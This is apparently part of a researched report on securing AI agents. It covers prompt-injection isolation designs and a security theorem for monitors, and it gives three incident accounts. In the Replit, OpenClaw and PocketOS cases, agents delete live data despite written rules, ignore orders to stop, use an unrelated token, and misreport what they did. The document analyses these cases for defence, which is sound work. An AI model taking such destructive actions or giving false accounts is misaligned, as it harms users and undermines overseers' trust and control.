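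In words, if an injection lets the attacker tell two possible secrets apart, some input to the reference agent must also let the attacker do so. An injection that makes the calendar assistant send its user's free times meets this condition, because an honest meeting request would have revealed them too. The condition is violated if an injection makes the assistant send a password reset code, since no request would make the reference agent reveal that code.

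The main theorem concerns an agent with a monitor that takes away certain tools the first time the agent reads untrusted text. Every such agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, under these conditions:

- Each injection causes a single tool call, to one of the tools that the monitor takes away.
- The moments at which the model obeys follow a schedule fixed in advance, so they don't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers.
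- The attacker can't observe refused calls or the timing of allowed ones.
- The monitor never gives the tools back.

The proof compares the real agent with the reference agent step by step. Before the first untrusted read, the model has read no injected instructions, so both agents take the same steps. Afterwards, the real agent may attempt an injected call, but the monitor blocks it, the attacker sees nothing, and the reference agent waits. All other steps are the same. The attacker therefore sees the same thing with either agent, so an injection reveals nothing more.

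The paper also proves or refutes security for 25 small example agents. Several resemble designs already described:

| Design | Result |
|---|---|
| Two models without tags | Leaks |
| Two models with tags | Secure, unless the attacker can see refused requests |
| Tags, with a plan that branches on the quarantined model's answer | Leaks |
| User approves a tool for its next use | Leaks |
| User approves the exact call | Secure, unless the attacker can time the replies |

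The tagged version is secure only because its monitor also blocks the honest reply. The version with a branch leaks because the attacker can tell which branch the agent took, even though each message contains only public information. CaMeL has a stricter mode designed to close that gap, which the paper leaves for future work. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES has the same gap, because its labels track data but not the order in which the agent acts.

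An AI coding agent helped write the proofs, and Isabelle, a proof checker like Lean, checked every one. These checks don't show whether the definition is the right one, and the definition is permissive in some cases. Suppose a service tells callers whether their guess at a four-digit PIN is correct, and an injection makes it send the PIN itself. For any two PINs, some guess would tell them apart, so the basic definition allows the injection, even though a single guess usually reveals very little. The paper's stricter version rules it out.

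The definition also does not account for usefulness. A monitor that refused every call would count as perfectly secure, and the main theorem's monitor would stop an agent from replying to an email after reading it. The definition does not cover harm without a leak either. An agent could refund a stranger and still count as relatively secure, because the refund reveals no secret. The definition does not apply to agents whose model chooses each action after seeing the last result, because they have no fixed plan to compare with.

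### False answers and trusted users

Keeping untrusted text away from the planner protects the agent's actions better than its answers. If an email contains an instruction to write an empty summary, the quarantined model may comply, and the user receives an empty summary even though the agent followed its plan. Costa and colleagues suggest a stricter rule under which a tool accepts only trusted arguments. But a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted, so the agent could never send one under this rule. The user may also act on a false answer, for example by paying an invoice that the agent has summarised wrongly.

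All these designs assume that the person giving the instructions is honest. In the shop, that person is the customer, and if her demand for an $800 refund goes straight to the planner, isolation doesn't stop it. The shop still needs its check on the refund tool. It could treat her messages as untrusted too and write the plan itself. The plan would look up the order, have a quarantined model extract the amount and the reason, and refer anything above $500 to a manager. Her words could then only fill in values, as on a web form, but the shop would lose most of the flexibility it wanted from an agent.

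An honest user can also bring untrusted text past the barrier. Willison warned in 2023 that people might copy hostile text into their own requests, or that a persuasive answer might lead them to paste private data into a stranger's website. Rules about tool calls don't apply to that pasting, because the user does it in their own browser.

### Writing the rules and approving the exceptions

CaMeL relies on users to write the rules and keep them up to date, which its designers count among its main limitations. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains why this task is harder for agents than for ordinary software, such as phone apps. A phone app's developer knows what the app is for and can list its permissions once. An agent's job changes with each request, so the right permissions change too, and someone or something has to work them out from a request in ordinary language.

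The labels can be wrong as well. A company might label its calendar as trusted because only employees use it, but if the calendar accepts outside invitations, strangers can write to it. The theorem about the monitor assumes an attacker can't write to any trusted source, so it wouldn't apply to that company.

When a rule blocks something legitimate, such as a message to Bob's new address, the system usually asks the user to approve it. Willison expected users to learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and the CaMeL paper lists the same problem as a limitation. An attacker who can trigger many approval requests needs the user to approve only one without reading it.

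A user's approval also protects her less if it covers a tool rather than a specific message. In the relative-security examples, a user who approves her reply to an email in effect approves the next use of the "send" tool, so an injected call can use that permission first to send something else. If the approval covers only the exact recipient and text, the injected call can send only the message she approved. This protects her only if she read the message before approving it, and showing every message in full makes each approval prompt longer.

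## Incident reports from deployed agents

An approval rule is reliable when software holds the action until the user answers, but if the rule is only text in the context, the agent can act without approval. In three widely reported incidents in 2025 and 2026, none involving an attacker, agents deleted real data without asking, even though they had written instructions about asking first.

### Replit, July 2025

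On Replit, people build software by describing what they want to an agent. Jason Lemkin, who founded the software-industry community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with it and posted about it as he went. He declared a "code and action freeze". Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the instruction as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and SaaStr reports eleven warnings in capital letters.

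Fortune (2025) describes the freeze as a protective measure for production systems, which hold live data, but no software imposed it. According to SaaStr, Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, and the app used a single database for both development and live data. Lemkin's team had assumed there were two. The agent needed to change the development data to do its ordinary work, and the same access let it change the live records.

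During the freeze, the agent deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version would not work in this case, but he tried anyway and recovered the data. The Stack reports that Replit's quick-start guide described the restore feature. The agent may have lacked this information. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had no access to the proper internal documents, according to TechTarget.

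Masad called the deletion unacceptable, and Replit began giving apps separate development and production databases. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database directly and reads it only through a read-only copy. But when a user publishes a new version of an app, changes the agent made to the structure of the development database, such as deleting a column, carry over to the production database. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so the protection then depends on the user reading the warning.

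Separate databases protect the data, but an agent can still edit the code during a freeze. Replit also promised a planning mode in which users can talk to the agent without risking changes. SaaStr welcomed this mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

Baracaldo blames the deletion on using a polite request where the system needed access control. That diagnosis fits the facts outsiders can check, because separate databases would have prevented the agent from deleting the live records, whatever command it wrote. Outsiders can't check what was in the model's context when it wrote the command because, as The Stack notes, Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

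### OpenClaw, February 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had it read a test inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. This went well for weeks, according to TechBriefly (2026). She then connected her real inbox and told the agent "don't action until I tell you to". It could run commands that searched her mail and moved messages to the trash, evidently without needing her approval.

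Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshot of the conversation. The agent set out to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, Yue asked what it was doing and then told it three times to stop, but it kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and ended the processes there.

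Yue attributed the failure to *compaction*. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation gets too long, the agent's software replaces the older part with a summary. She wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that the agent lost her instruction in the process.

Her explanation is plausible, because summaries leave things out, and it would explain why the same approach worked on a small inbox. But it is an inference, and CoClaw, an unofficial site about OpenClaw, notes that the public documents do not independently confirm it. Someone would have to check the summary to see whether the instruction was missing.

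Compaction also can't explain why the agent didn't obey Yue's orders to stop, because she sent them while the deletion was under way. The software may have held her messages until the current run of commands ended, or the model may have received them and continued anyway, and the screenshot doesn't show which.

Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails* reports that the agent later acknowledged breaking her instruction. That seems odd if the instruction had disappeared, though the agent may have found it in a stored log, or Yue may have repeated it when she complained. Yue was also unsure of the cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that another user suggested instructions to be proactive were the cause. Yue replied that she had deleted all such instructions she could find beforehand,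 but might have missed something.

If Yue's account is right, the rule was no longer in the model's context, so the model did not disregard it. Putting the rule in the system prompt might have helped, since an agent's software normally supplies that text with every call to the model. It would not have helped if the model had the rule and ignored it. A check that held every delete command until Yue approved it would have worked in both cases, provided the agent had no other way to reach the mail.

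Reports differ on the damage. TechBriefly reports more than 200 deleted emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails. The commands in the screenshot moved messages to the trash, so the loss may not have been permanent. Yue's posts mention no later change to OpenClaw. CoClaw notes that OpenClaw already treated approval and stopping an agent as separate problems, but the public documents do not show how Yue had set up her copy.

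### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations and payments. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, writes that Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a *staging environment*, a separate copy of a system for testing. When the agent ran into a mismatched credential, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

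To do this, the agent needed a *token*, a string of characters that software uses as a password. It found one in a file unrelated to its task and sent Railway a single request. Within nine seconds, that request had deleted the production database and the backups that Railway kept on the same volume.

Crane says this broke both Cursor's built-in rules and his project's own. The main rule prohibits destructive *git* commands unless the user asks for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, so the rule's wording doesn't cover a request to Railway, although its purpose clearly extends to deleting a company's database. To that extent the agent had to infer the limit, as in AuthorizationBench, which Zhang and colleagues built from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority. Another rule, never to guess, is broad enough to apply but too vague to turn into a fixed check.

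Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. He writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab disputes this and lists tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment. He concedes that Railway did not make the choice between them obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the job required.

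A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. The workspace and project tokens limit where a program can act, but Abdelwahab does not say they limit which operations it can perform. If Crane needed to manage domains for the live system, a token for that environment might still have allowed the agent to delete the live volume.

Before the PocketOS incident, Railway gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its dashboard, but deletions requested directly by programs took effect at once. The company knew about this difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked about recovering a volume deleted on 13 April, less than two weeks before the incident. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to dashboard deletions.

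After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the two-day window for reversing a volume's deletion to requests made by programs, and it also delayed the deletion of backups. An agent can still delete a volume, but the owner now has time to reverse it. The change does not cover data deleted by a command inside the database, which leaves the volume in place. A later customer, docrocket-mad, described losing data this way in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. Someone replied in the thread that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had set up backups.

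Accounts of the PocketOS loss changed within days. When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, he had restored a three-month-old backup and was helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. He later posted that Railway had recovered the data. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that both he and Railway's chief executive said the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in touch. Railway says the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware also reports the recovery. The harm therefore seems to have been an outage and a weekend of emergency work rather than the permanent loss of three months of records.

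### What a case report can show

A single incident is enough to disprove the claim that a written rule makes an action impossible. The Replit case is the clearest counterexample, if Lemkin's account of his instructions is accurate. Yue's case shows that an agent given an instruction once may not still follow it an hour later.

Incidents can also reveal which layer of protection was missing. The companies confirmed Replit's shared database, PocketOS's broad token and Railway's immediate deletions, which were all features of ordinary software. Separate databases at Replit, or a 48-hour delay at Railway, would have preserved the data even if the agent had written exactly the same commands. No one can know whether a more firmly worded prompt would have done so, because it might or might not have changed the commands.

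Safeguards outside the model can also fail. Crane cites a Cursor employee who acknowledged in December 2025 that there was a critical bug in Plan Mode, a setting meant to restrict the agent to reading until the user approves its plan. In July 2026, developers disclosed that agents under test had reached real systems despite written scope limits and intended isolation, which is further evidence that such safeguards fail when people misconfigure them.

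Incident reports cannot provide a failure rate because they don't show how many violations went unreported. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents with a written rule against deletion ran 10 million sessions in a year and that three violations became public. If those were the only violations, the rate would be about one in 3.3 million sessions. If only one violation in 10,000 became public, the rate would be about one in 333, with the same news coverage. Counts of user complaints can't provide a rate either, since they don't include the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

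Publicity also depends on who was affected. Lemkin was already posting about his experiment, and an alignment director losing control of her own agent is newsworthy. An agent that stops and asks for permission doesn't make the news, so incident reports can't show how often written rules prevent harm. The experiments that compared agents with and without a stated limit are much better evidence on that question. The low violation rates they found are compatible with these incidents, because even a rare failure will happen many times across millions of sessions.

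Anyone who counts incidents should also check how they ended. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a monitor that collects news reports automatically, refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin recovered the data. The monitor's entry on PocketOS, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), likewise lists significant data loss. Both summaries are labeled as AI-generated.

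### Why a confession is not an explanation

Lemkin and Crane each asked their agent to explain its actions. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". Cursor's agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane presents this as a confession, and ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* quotes a security executive who also finds it revealing.

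But a model produces such an explanation after the event, as it produces any other text, by continuing what is in its context. By then the context typically contains the command, the result, the rules and an angry question. In the question Tom's Hardware quotes, Lemkin already accused the agent of deleting the database without permission during a freeze. An apology is a likely continuation of that conversation, whatever caused the deletion. A different model, given the same transcript and told it was the agent, could probably write much the same confession for something it hadn't done.

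Nothing in the process ties the explanation to the computation that produced the command, so a false explanation could sound as believable as a true one. People often say they "panicked" after a mistake like this, and the model learned from what people write. The explanation might still be correct, and the Cursor agent's guess about staging is a believable mistake.

The Replit agent's other statements included factual errors. It was wrong about the restore feature, and it wrote that it had destroyed "months of work" when Lemkin was on the ninth day of his project. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's statements about the database. The agents in Leong's experiments also often misreported what they had deleted.

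Futurism calls Crane's account of the incident "not wholly reliable" because it depends so heavily on the agent's own diagnosis. Railway can confirm that it received a valid request to delete the volume, but its records of that request can't show that the agent was trying to fix a credential.

Some parts of a confession are useful because people can check them. Crane compared the rules the agent quoted with Cursor's published prompt and his own project files, and found them consistent. A log of the agent's commands is better evidence of what it did than the confession is. Any reasoning the agent wrote before the deletion would also be more informative than an apology afterwards, because that text was in the context when the model wrote the command and could have influenced it. That reasoning might still leave out whatever mattered most to the decision.

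To find the cause, someone would have to restore the context from just before the deletion and run the agent many times, changing one thing at a time. If removing the mismatched credential stopped the deletions, that would support Crane's account. If removing the written rules didn't change how often the agent deleted the volume, the rules probably had little influence in that situation, even though the agent quoted them afterwards.

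## Surveys of how deployed products hold their policies

In all three incidents, the rule about asking first existed only as text for the agent to read. Wang, Li and Tian's *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026) looked at how common this is. It reviewed 59 academic papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins available by April 2026, and recorded how people take part in agents' security decisions.

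Of the 21 products, 16 let someone limit which files, tools or networks the agent can reach, 15 have a person approve actions while the agent works, and 14 let someone write a policy. No product has people label data as trusted or untrusted, which is the approach behind CaMeL and FIDES, and none checks each action against the user's original request. Thirteen of the papers propose one of these two methods.

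The zeros depend partly on the survey's definitions. For example, Salesforce labels data inside its platform, but Wang and colleagues don't count these labels because users can't see them. The survey also relied on public documents, so it may have missed checks that companies don't disclose.

The survey argues that companies settled on human decisions because these are more reliable than a model's judgement. It can't show this, because it counted features and didn't measure how often policies were breached. Companies might equally have chosen approval prompts because they are easy to build.

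### Who writes the rule

One product can have several *policy layers*, meaning separate places where someone can set rules. Claude Code has three. A user can write instructions in ordinary language in a file called CLAUDE.md, a developer can write *hooks* (small programs that run at set moments, such as before a command), and a blocklist stops particular commands. Wang and colleagues rank such layers by how reliably they constrain the agent, from least to most:

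| What applies the rule | Examples |
|---|---|
| The agent's own model, which reads the rule as text | CLAUDE.md, Cursor's rules files |
| A second model | CrewAI's judge model |
| Code that a developer attaches to the agent | Claude Code's hooks, LangChain's middleware |
| A separate rules engine | Codex's rules, Gemini CLI's policy file |
| The operating system or cloud platform | Windsurf's list of files to ignore, permissions in Amazon Bedrock |

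In the survey, 5 of 14 policy layers in products rely on the agent to follow written instructions, compared with none of the 13 academic proposals for writing policies. The absence of such academic proposals is not very surprising, since a researcher would have little to publish about a defence that was just a line in the prompt. The survey also excludes fully automated defences, which may be why it doesn't include methods that train a model to obey its prompt.

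The figure of five is approximate. The survey's table lists 14 policy layers from 11 products, and only two of them, CLAUDE.md and Cursor's rules files, consist of plain language. The survey's text reaches five by including others that are not in the table, such as the planning instructions of the coding agent Devin. Both counts weight each layer equally, regardless of how many people use it.

The survey also found that who writes a policy predicts how a product enforces it. End users write plain language, which only a model can apply. Developers write configuration files or code, which software can apply directly. Security specialists write rules in formal policy languages, which rules engines apply. Wang and colleagues conclude that end users get the weakest enforcement by default and can't get stronger enforcement without becoming developers.

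Their own examples suggest that this is too strong. They attribute four policy layers to end users, and code enforces two of them: Claude Code's blocklist and the options that a user of GitHub's Copilot CLI can set when starting a session. A rule's format therefore predicts its enforcement better than its author does. For example, a user who adds a download command to a blocklist gets a fixed check on that command. Writing "don't download anything" in CLAUDE.md covers far more ways of downloading, but compliance depends on the agent's model.

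Software could translate the user's sentence into a rule, but the translation can be incomplete. Wang and colleagues cite AgentSpec, a system in which a model generated about 71% of the constraints a task needed. At that rate, about three of a shop's ten rules would never reach the engine, and the shop would get no notice of which ones were missing.

### Approval and its erosion

Approval prompts give end users real enforcement, but a single request to reorganise some code can produce dozens of them. Products reduce the number of prompts in ways that also weaken the protection. The most common way is an "always allow" button, and each click permanently expands what the agent may do without asking. Only two products in the survey, Cursor and OpenClaw, had a way to narrow those permissions again.

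Another method is to let the agent act freely inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area of the computer, and ask permission only when it needs to go outside. According to the survey, Anthropic reported that this cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, so a task with 50 prompts would have 8. The user can then give each prompt more attention, but the agent can still damage anything valuable inside the sandbox without asking.

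The evidence that people stop reading such prompts is weaker than Wang and colleagues imply. They write that users click through more than 90% of browser security warnings, but the study they cite is about security analysts' views of alarms. The worry is plausible, and Willison shared it, but the survey includes no test of how carefully people read an agent's requests.

### Strict rules, fuzzy rules

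A policy in plain language is sometimes the only one available. Baracaldo, a researcher at IBM, proposed a framework in September 2026 for deciding when that is acceptable. It places each policy on a scale from *strict*, with a precise definition, to *fuzzy*, where people may disagree about what counts as a violation. It places each enforcement mechanism on another scale, from *soft*, which depends on a model and may fail, to *hard*, which is deterministic and often comes with a guarantee. Her main examples fit as follows:

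| Policy | Definition | Mechanism | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block words on a banned list | Strict | Compare the text with the list | Hard |
| Remove identity numbers | Strict | Search for the number's pattern | Hard |
| Avoid flattery | Fuzzy | Adjust the model's computation as it runs | Soft |
| Protect a database | Strict | Access control outside the model | Hard |
| Protect a database | Strict | An instruction in the prompt | Soft |

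She accepts every row except the last. Researchers are still studying what counts as harmful flattery, so nobody can write code that recognises it reliably. The best available method makes it rarer, and doing nothing could be dangerous, because some people have come to serious harm after long conversations with chatbots that encouraged their delusions. Someone who relies on a prompt to protect a database, however, gives up a guarantee that access control could provide. Baracaldo thinks people do this because anyone can easily try to enforce any policy by typing it into a prompt.

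The test is therefore whether a better mechanism exists, so the same soft mechanism can pass for one policy and fail for another. The shop's $500 limit is like the database example, where a better mechanism exists, while "Refund only genuine complaints" is closer to the flattery example.

A "hard" check can still be inaccurate. A search for the pattern of a US Social Security number misses one written out in words, and it removes an order number with the same format. Baracaldo's example also covers names, which have no pattern to search for. Her banned-word list misses hateful sentences made of ordinary words, so she suggests running a trained classifier alongside it.

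The framework also gives a company no way to weigh the damage from a breach against the ordinary work a mechanism blocks. In AgentDojo's team-chat setting, NOMOS's fixed rules stopped every attack but also stopped most of the agent's ordinary work. A company might reasonably prefer a softer mechanism there if a breach would do little damage.

Baracaldo also warns that a model counts as only one layer of defence, however well trained and prompted, and argues that it can't guard itself. This may need qualifying, because a second copy with a fresh context did help in the airline experiments of Kang and colleagues, though it would still share the first copy's weaknesses.

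Real products must also apply several policies at once, and these can conflict. In Baracaldo's example, one policy forbids an agent from sending email, while another requires it to alert an emergency contact if the user is at risk of self-harm. Traditional rules engines resolve such conflicts with a fixed order of precedence. Some current products for language models pick the policy whose wording most resembles the user's request, so rewording the request might change which policy applies.

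Her paper is mostly an argument about design, supported by other people's experiments. In one of these, agents went on to take a dangerous action in 64.7% of the runs where they encountered a simulated error, such as a missing file. That result is a good reason to put some limits outside the model. But unlike several of the experiments on tool calls, this one didn't compare an instruction with access control for the same rule.

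### What users complain about

Neither Baracaldo nor the product survey counts how often agents break rules in ordinary use. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, come closer by studying what users report. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model picked out posts in which an agent had handled a delegated task in a way the user didn't expect. It found 4,367, or 2.7% of the total, and divided them into 6,623 separate complaints in 23 categories. Five of the categories are especially relevant to policies:

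| Complaint | Number | Share of complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| Acted outside the scope of the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Took a serious step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Exposed information | 163 | 2.5% |
| Bypassed or disabled a safety control | 88 | 1.3% |

The 1.3% is the share of complaints that report agents bypassing safety controls, so, like the study's other shares, it also depends on how much people complain about everything else. The rate per task is unknown because nobody knows how many tasks these users delegated.

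The share of complaints in a group of four categories that includes ignored instructions fell from 31.4% to 20.7% over the study's 18 months, while complaints about wasted time and money took up a growing share. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models may have become better at following instructions, but the shares alone can't confirm it, because a category's share also falls when other complaints increase. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users post 100 complaints in a month, 10 of them about ignored instructions and 30 about agents that run on without making progress. If the second kind doubles and nothing else changes, complaints about ignored instructions fall from 10% to 7.7% of the total, even though there are still 10 of them.

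People also choose what to post, and they can only post about what they have noticed. If an agent switched off a security setting but finished the job, the user may have been satisfied and posted no complaint. The model that sorted the posts also missed about a third of the failures, averaged across categories, in a sample of 95 posts that two of the researchers labelled by hand. Of the failures it reported, 95% were correct.

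The researchers tested whether complaints on Reddit reflect what users experience by showing written scenarios to 73 frequent users of agents. Each person judged five of the 23 categories of failure and reported whether they had experienced each one. Of the 17 people asked about bypassed safety controls, five said they had experienced that failure. Across all the categories, how often people complained about a failure on Reddit had almost no relation to how many participants had experienced it.

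Five of 17 is 29%, but with so few people the true share among similar users could be from about 10% to 56%. The 29% counts anyone who has ever seen the failure, so it isn't a failure rate per task. If each of the 17 had delegated 50 tasks, all with the same independent risk, a risk of about 0.7% per task would produce that 29%. With 1,000 tasks each, the risk would be about 0.035%.

Participants rated bypassed safety controls as the most serious failure, at 4.24 out of 5, and generally expected more serious failures to be harder to notice. Among people who had experienced a failure, the most common long-term response was to change the agent's instructions (36% of the remedies they described). People who had only imagined the failure were more likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions. When an agent had exceeded its authority, however, users leaned towards changing its permissions,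 which doesn't rely on the agent reading another rule.

### What official guidance asks for

Security bodies give developers similar advice to Baracaldo's. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in December 2025 against treating prompt injection like SQL injection, an older attack on databases, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Developers can fix SQL injection flaws by keeping commands and data apart, but he thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as completely.

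He therefore asks developers to limit the damage with deterministic safeguards outside the model. One simple rule is that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A customer can request a refund but can't grant one, so an agent that has read her message should only be able to submit the request. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker usually has to refine an attack and the failures may reveal the early attempts. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests a language model may be a poor fit for it.

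David C links to published research, including the CaMeL paper and *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents*, but gives no attack success rates of his own. He says that marking outside text as data can make injection harder. The tests of spotlighting support this for fixed attacks but hardly at all for adaptive ones.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, advises developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. It recommends keeping passwords out of the prompt, enforcing permissions in a deterministic, auditable system, and using separate agents for tasks that need different levels of access. One of its examples is a bank's chatbot whose prompt contains a $5,000 daily transaction limit. A customer who learns the limit gains little if the bank's own software enforces it, but secrecy won't protect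 the bank for long if only the prompt does.

OWASP supports this mainly with links to collections of leaked prompts. These are good evidence that prompts leak, but they don't measure how often a model breaks a rule in its prompt. OWASP bases its advice about permissions on general security principles instead.

On 1 May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia (ASD's ACSC), the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance titled *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It asks organisations to anticipate what could go wrong and to monitor their agents in use. It also asks them to consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since a simpler tool may carry less risk, or the organisation may be able to drop the task. A law firm's summary, A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems*, adds that organisations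 should build in security controls from the outset and start with lower-risk tasks. For the shop, that might mean letting the agent answer questions about deliveries for some months before it gets a refund tool.

NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes a plan to adapt the agency's existing catalogue of security controls to AI. An *overlay* is a complete set of controls for one kind of system, with guidance on applying them. The NIST project page proposes one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents. A concept paper like this sets out which uses the controls should cover, so it is not evidence of whether prompts can enforce a policy.

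The bluntest advice comes from security staff at AWS and a fellow of the SANS Institute, a training organisation, who write that "the model is never the control" in guidance covered by Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. They want a policy engine, such as Cedar, to block every tool call that no rule permits. AWS sells a product that uses Cedar, so it has a financial interest in the recommendation. The article's figures cover how many organisations govern their use of AI and how much breaches cost. They don't measure how well a policy engine or a prompt enforces rules, so the experiments on tool calls support this advice much better than these figures do.
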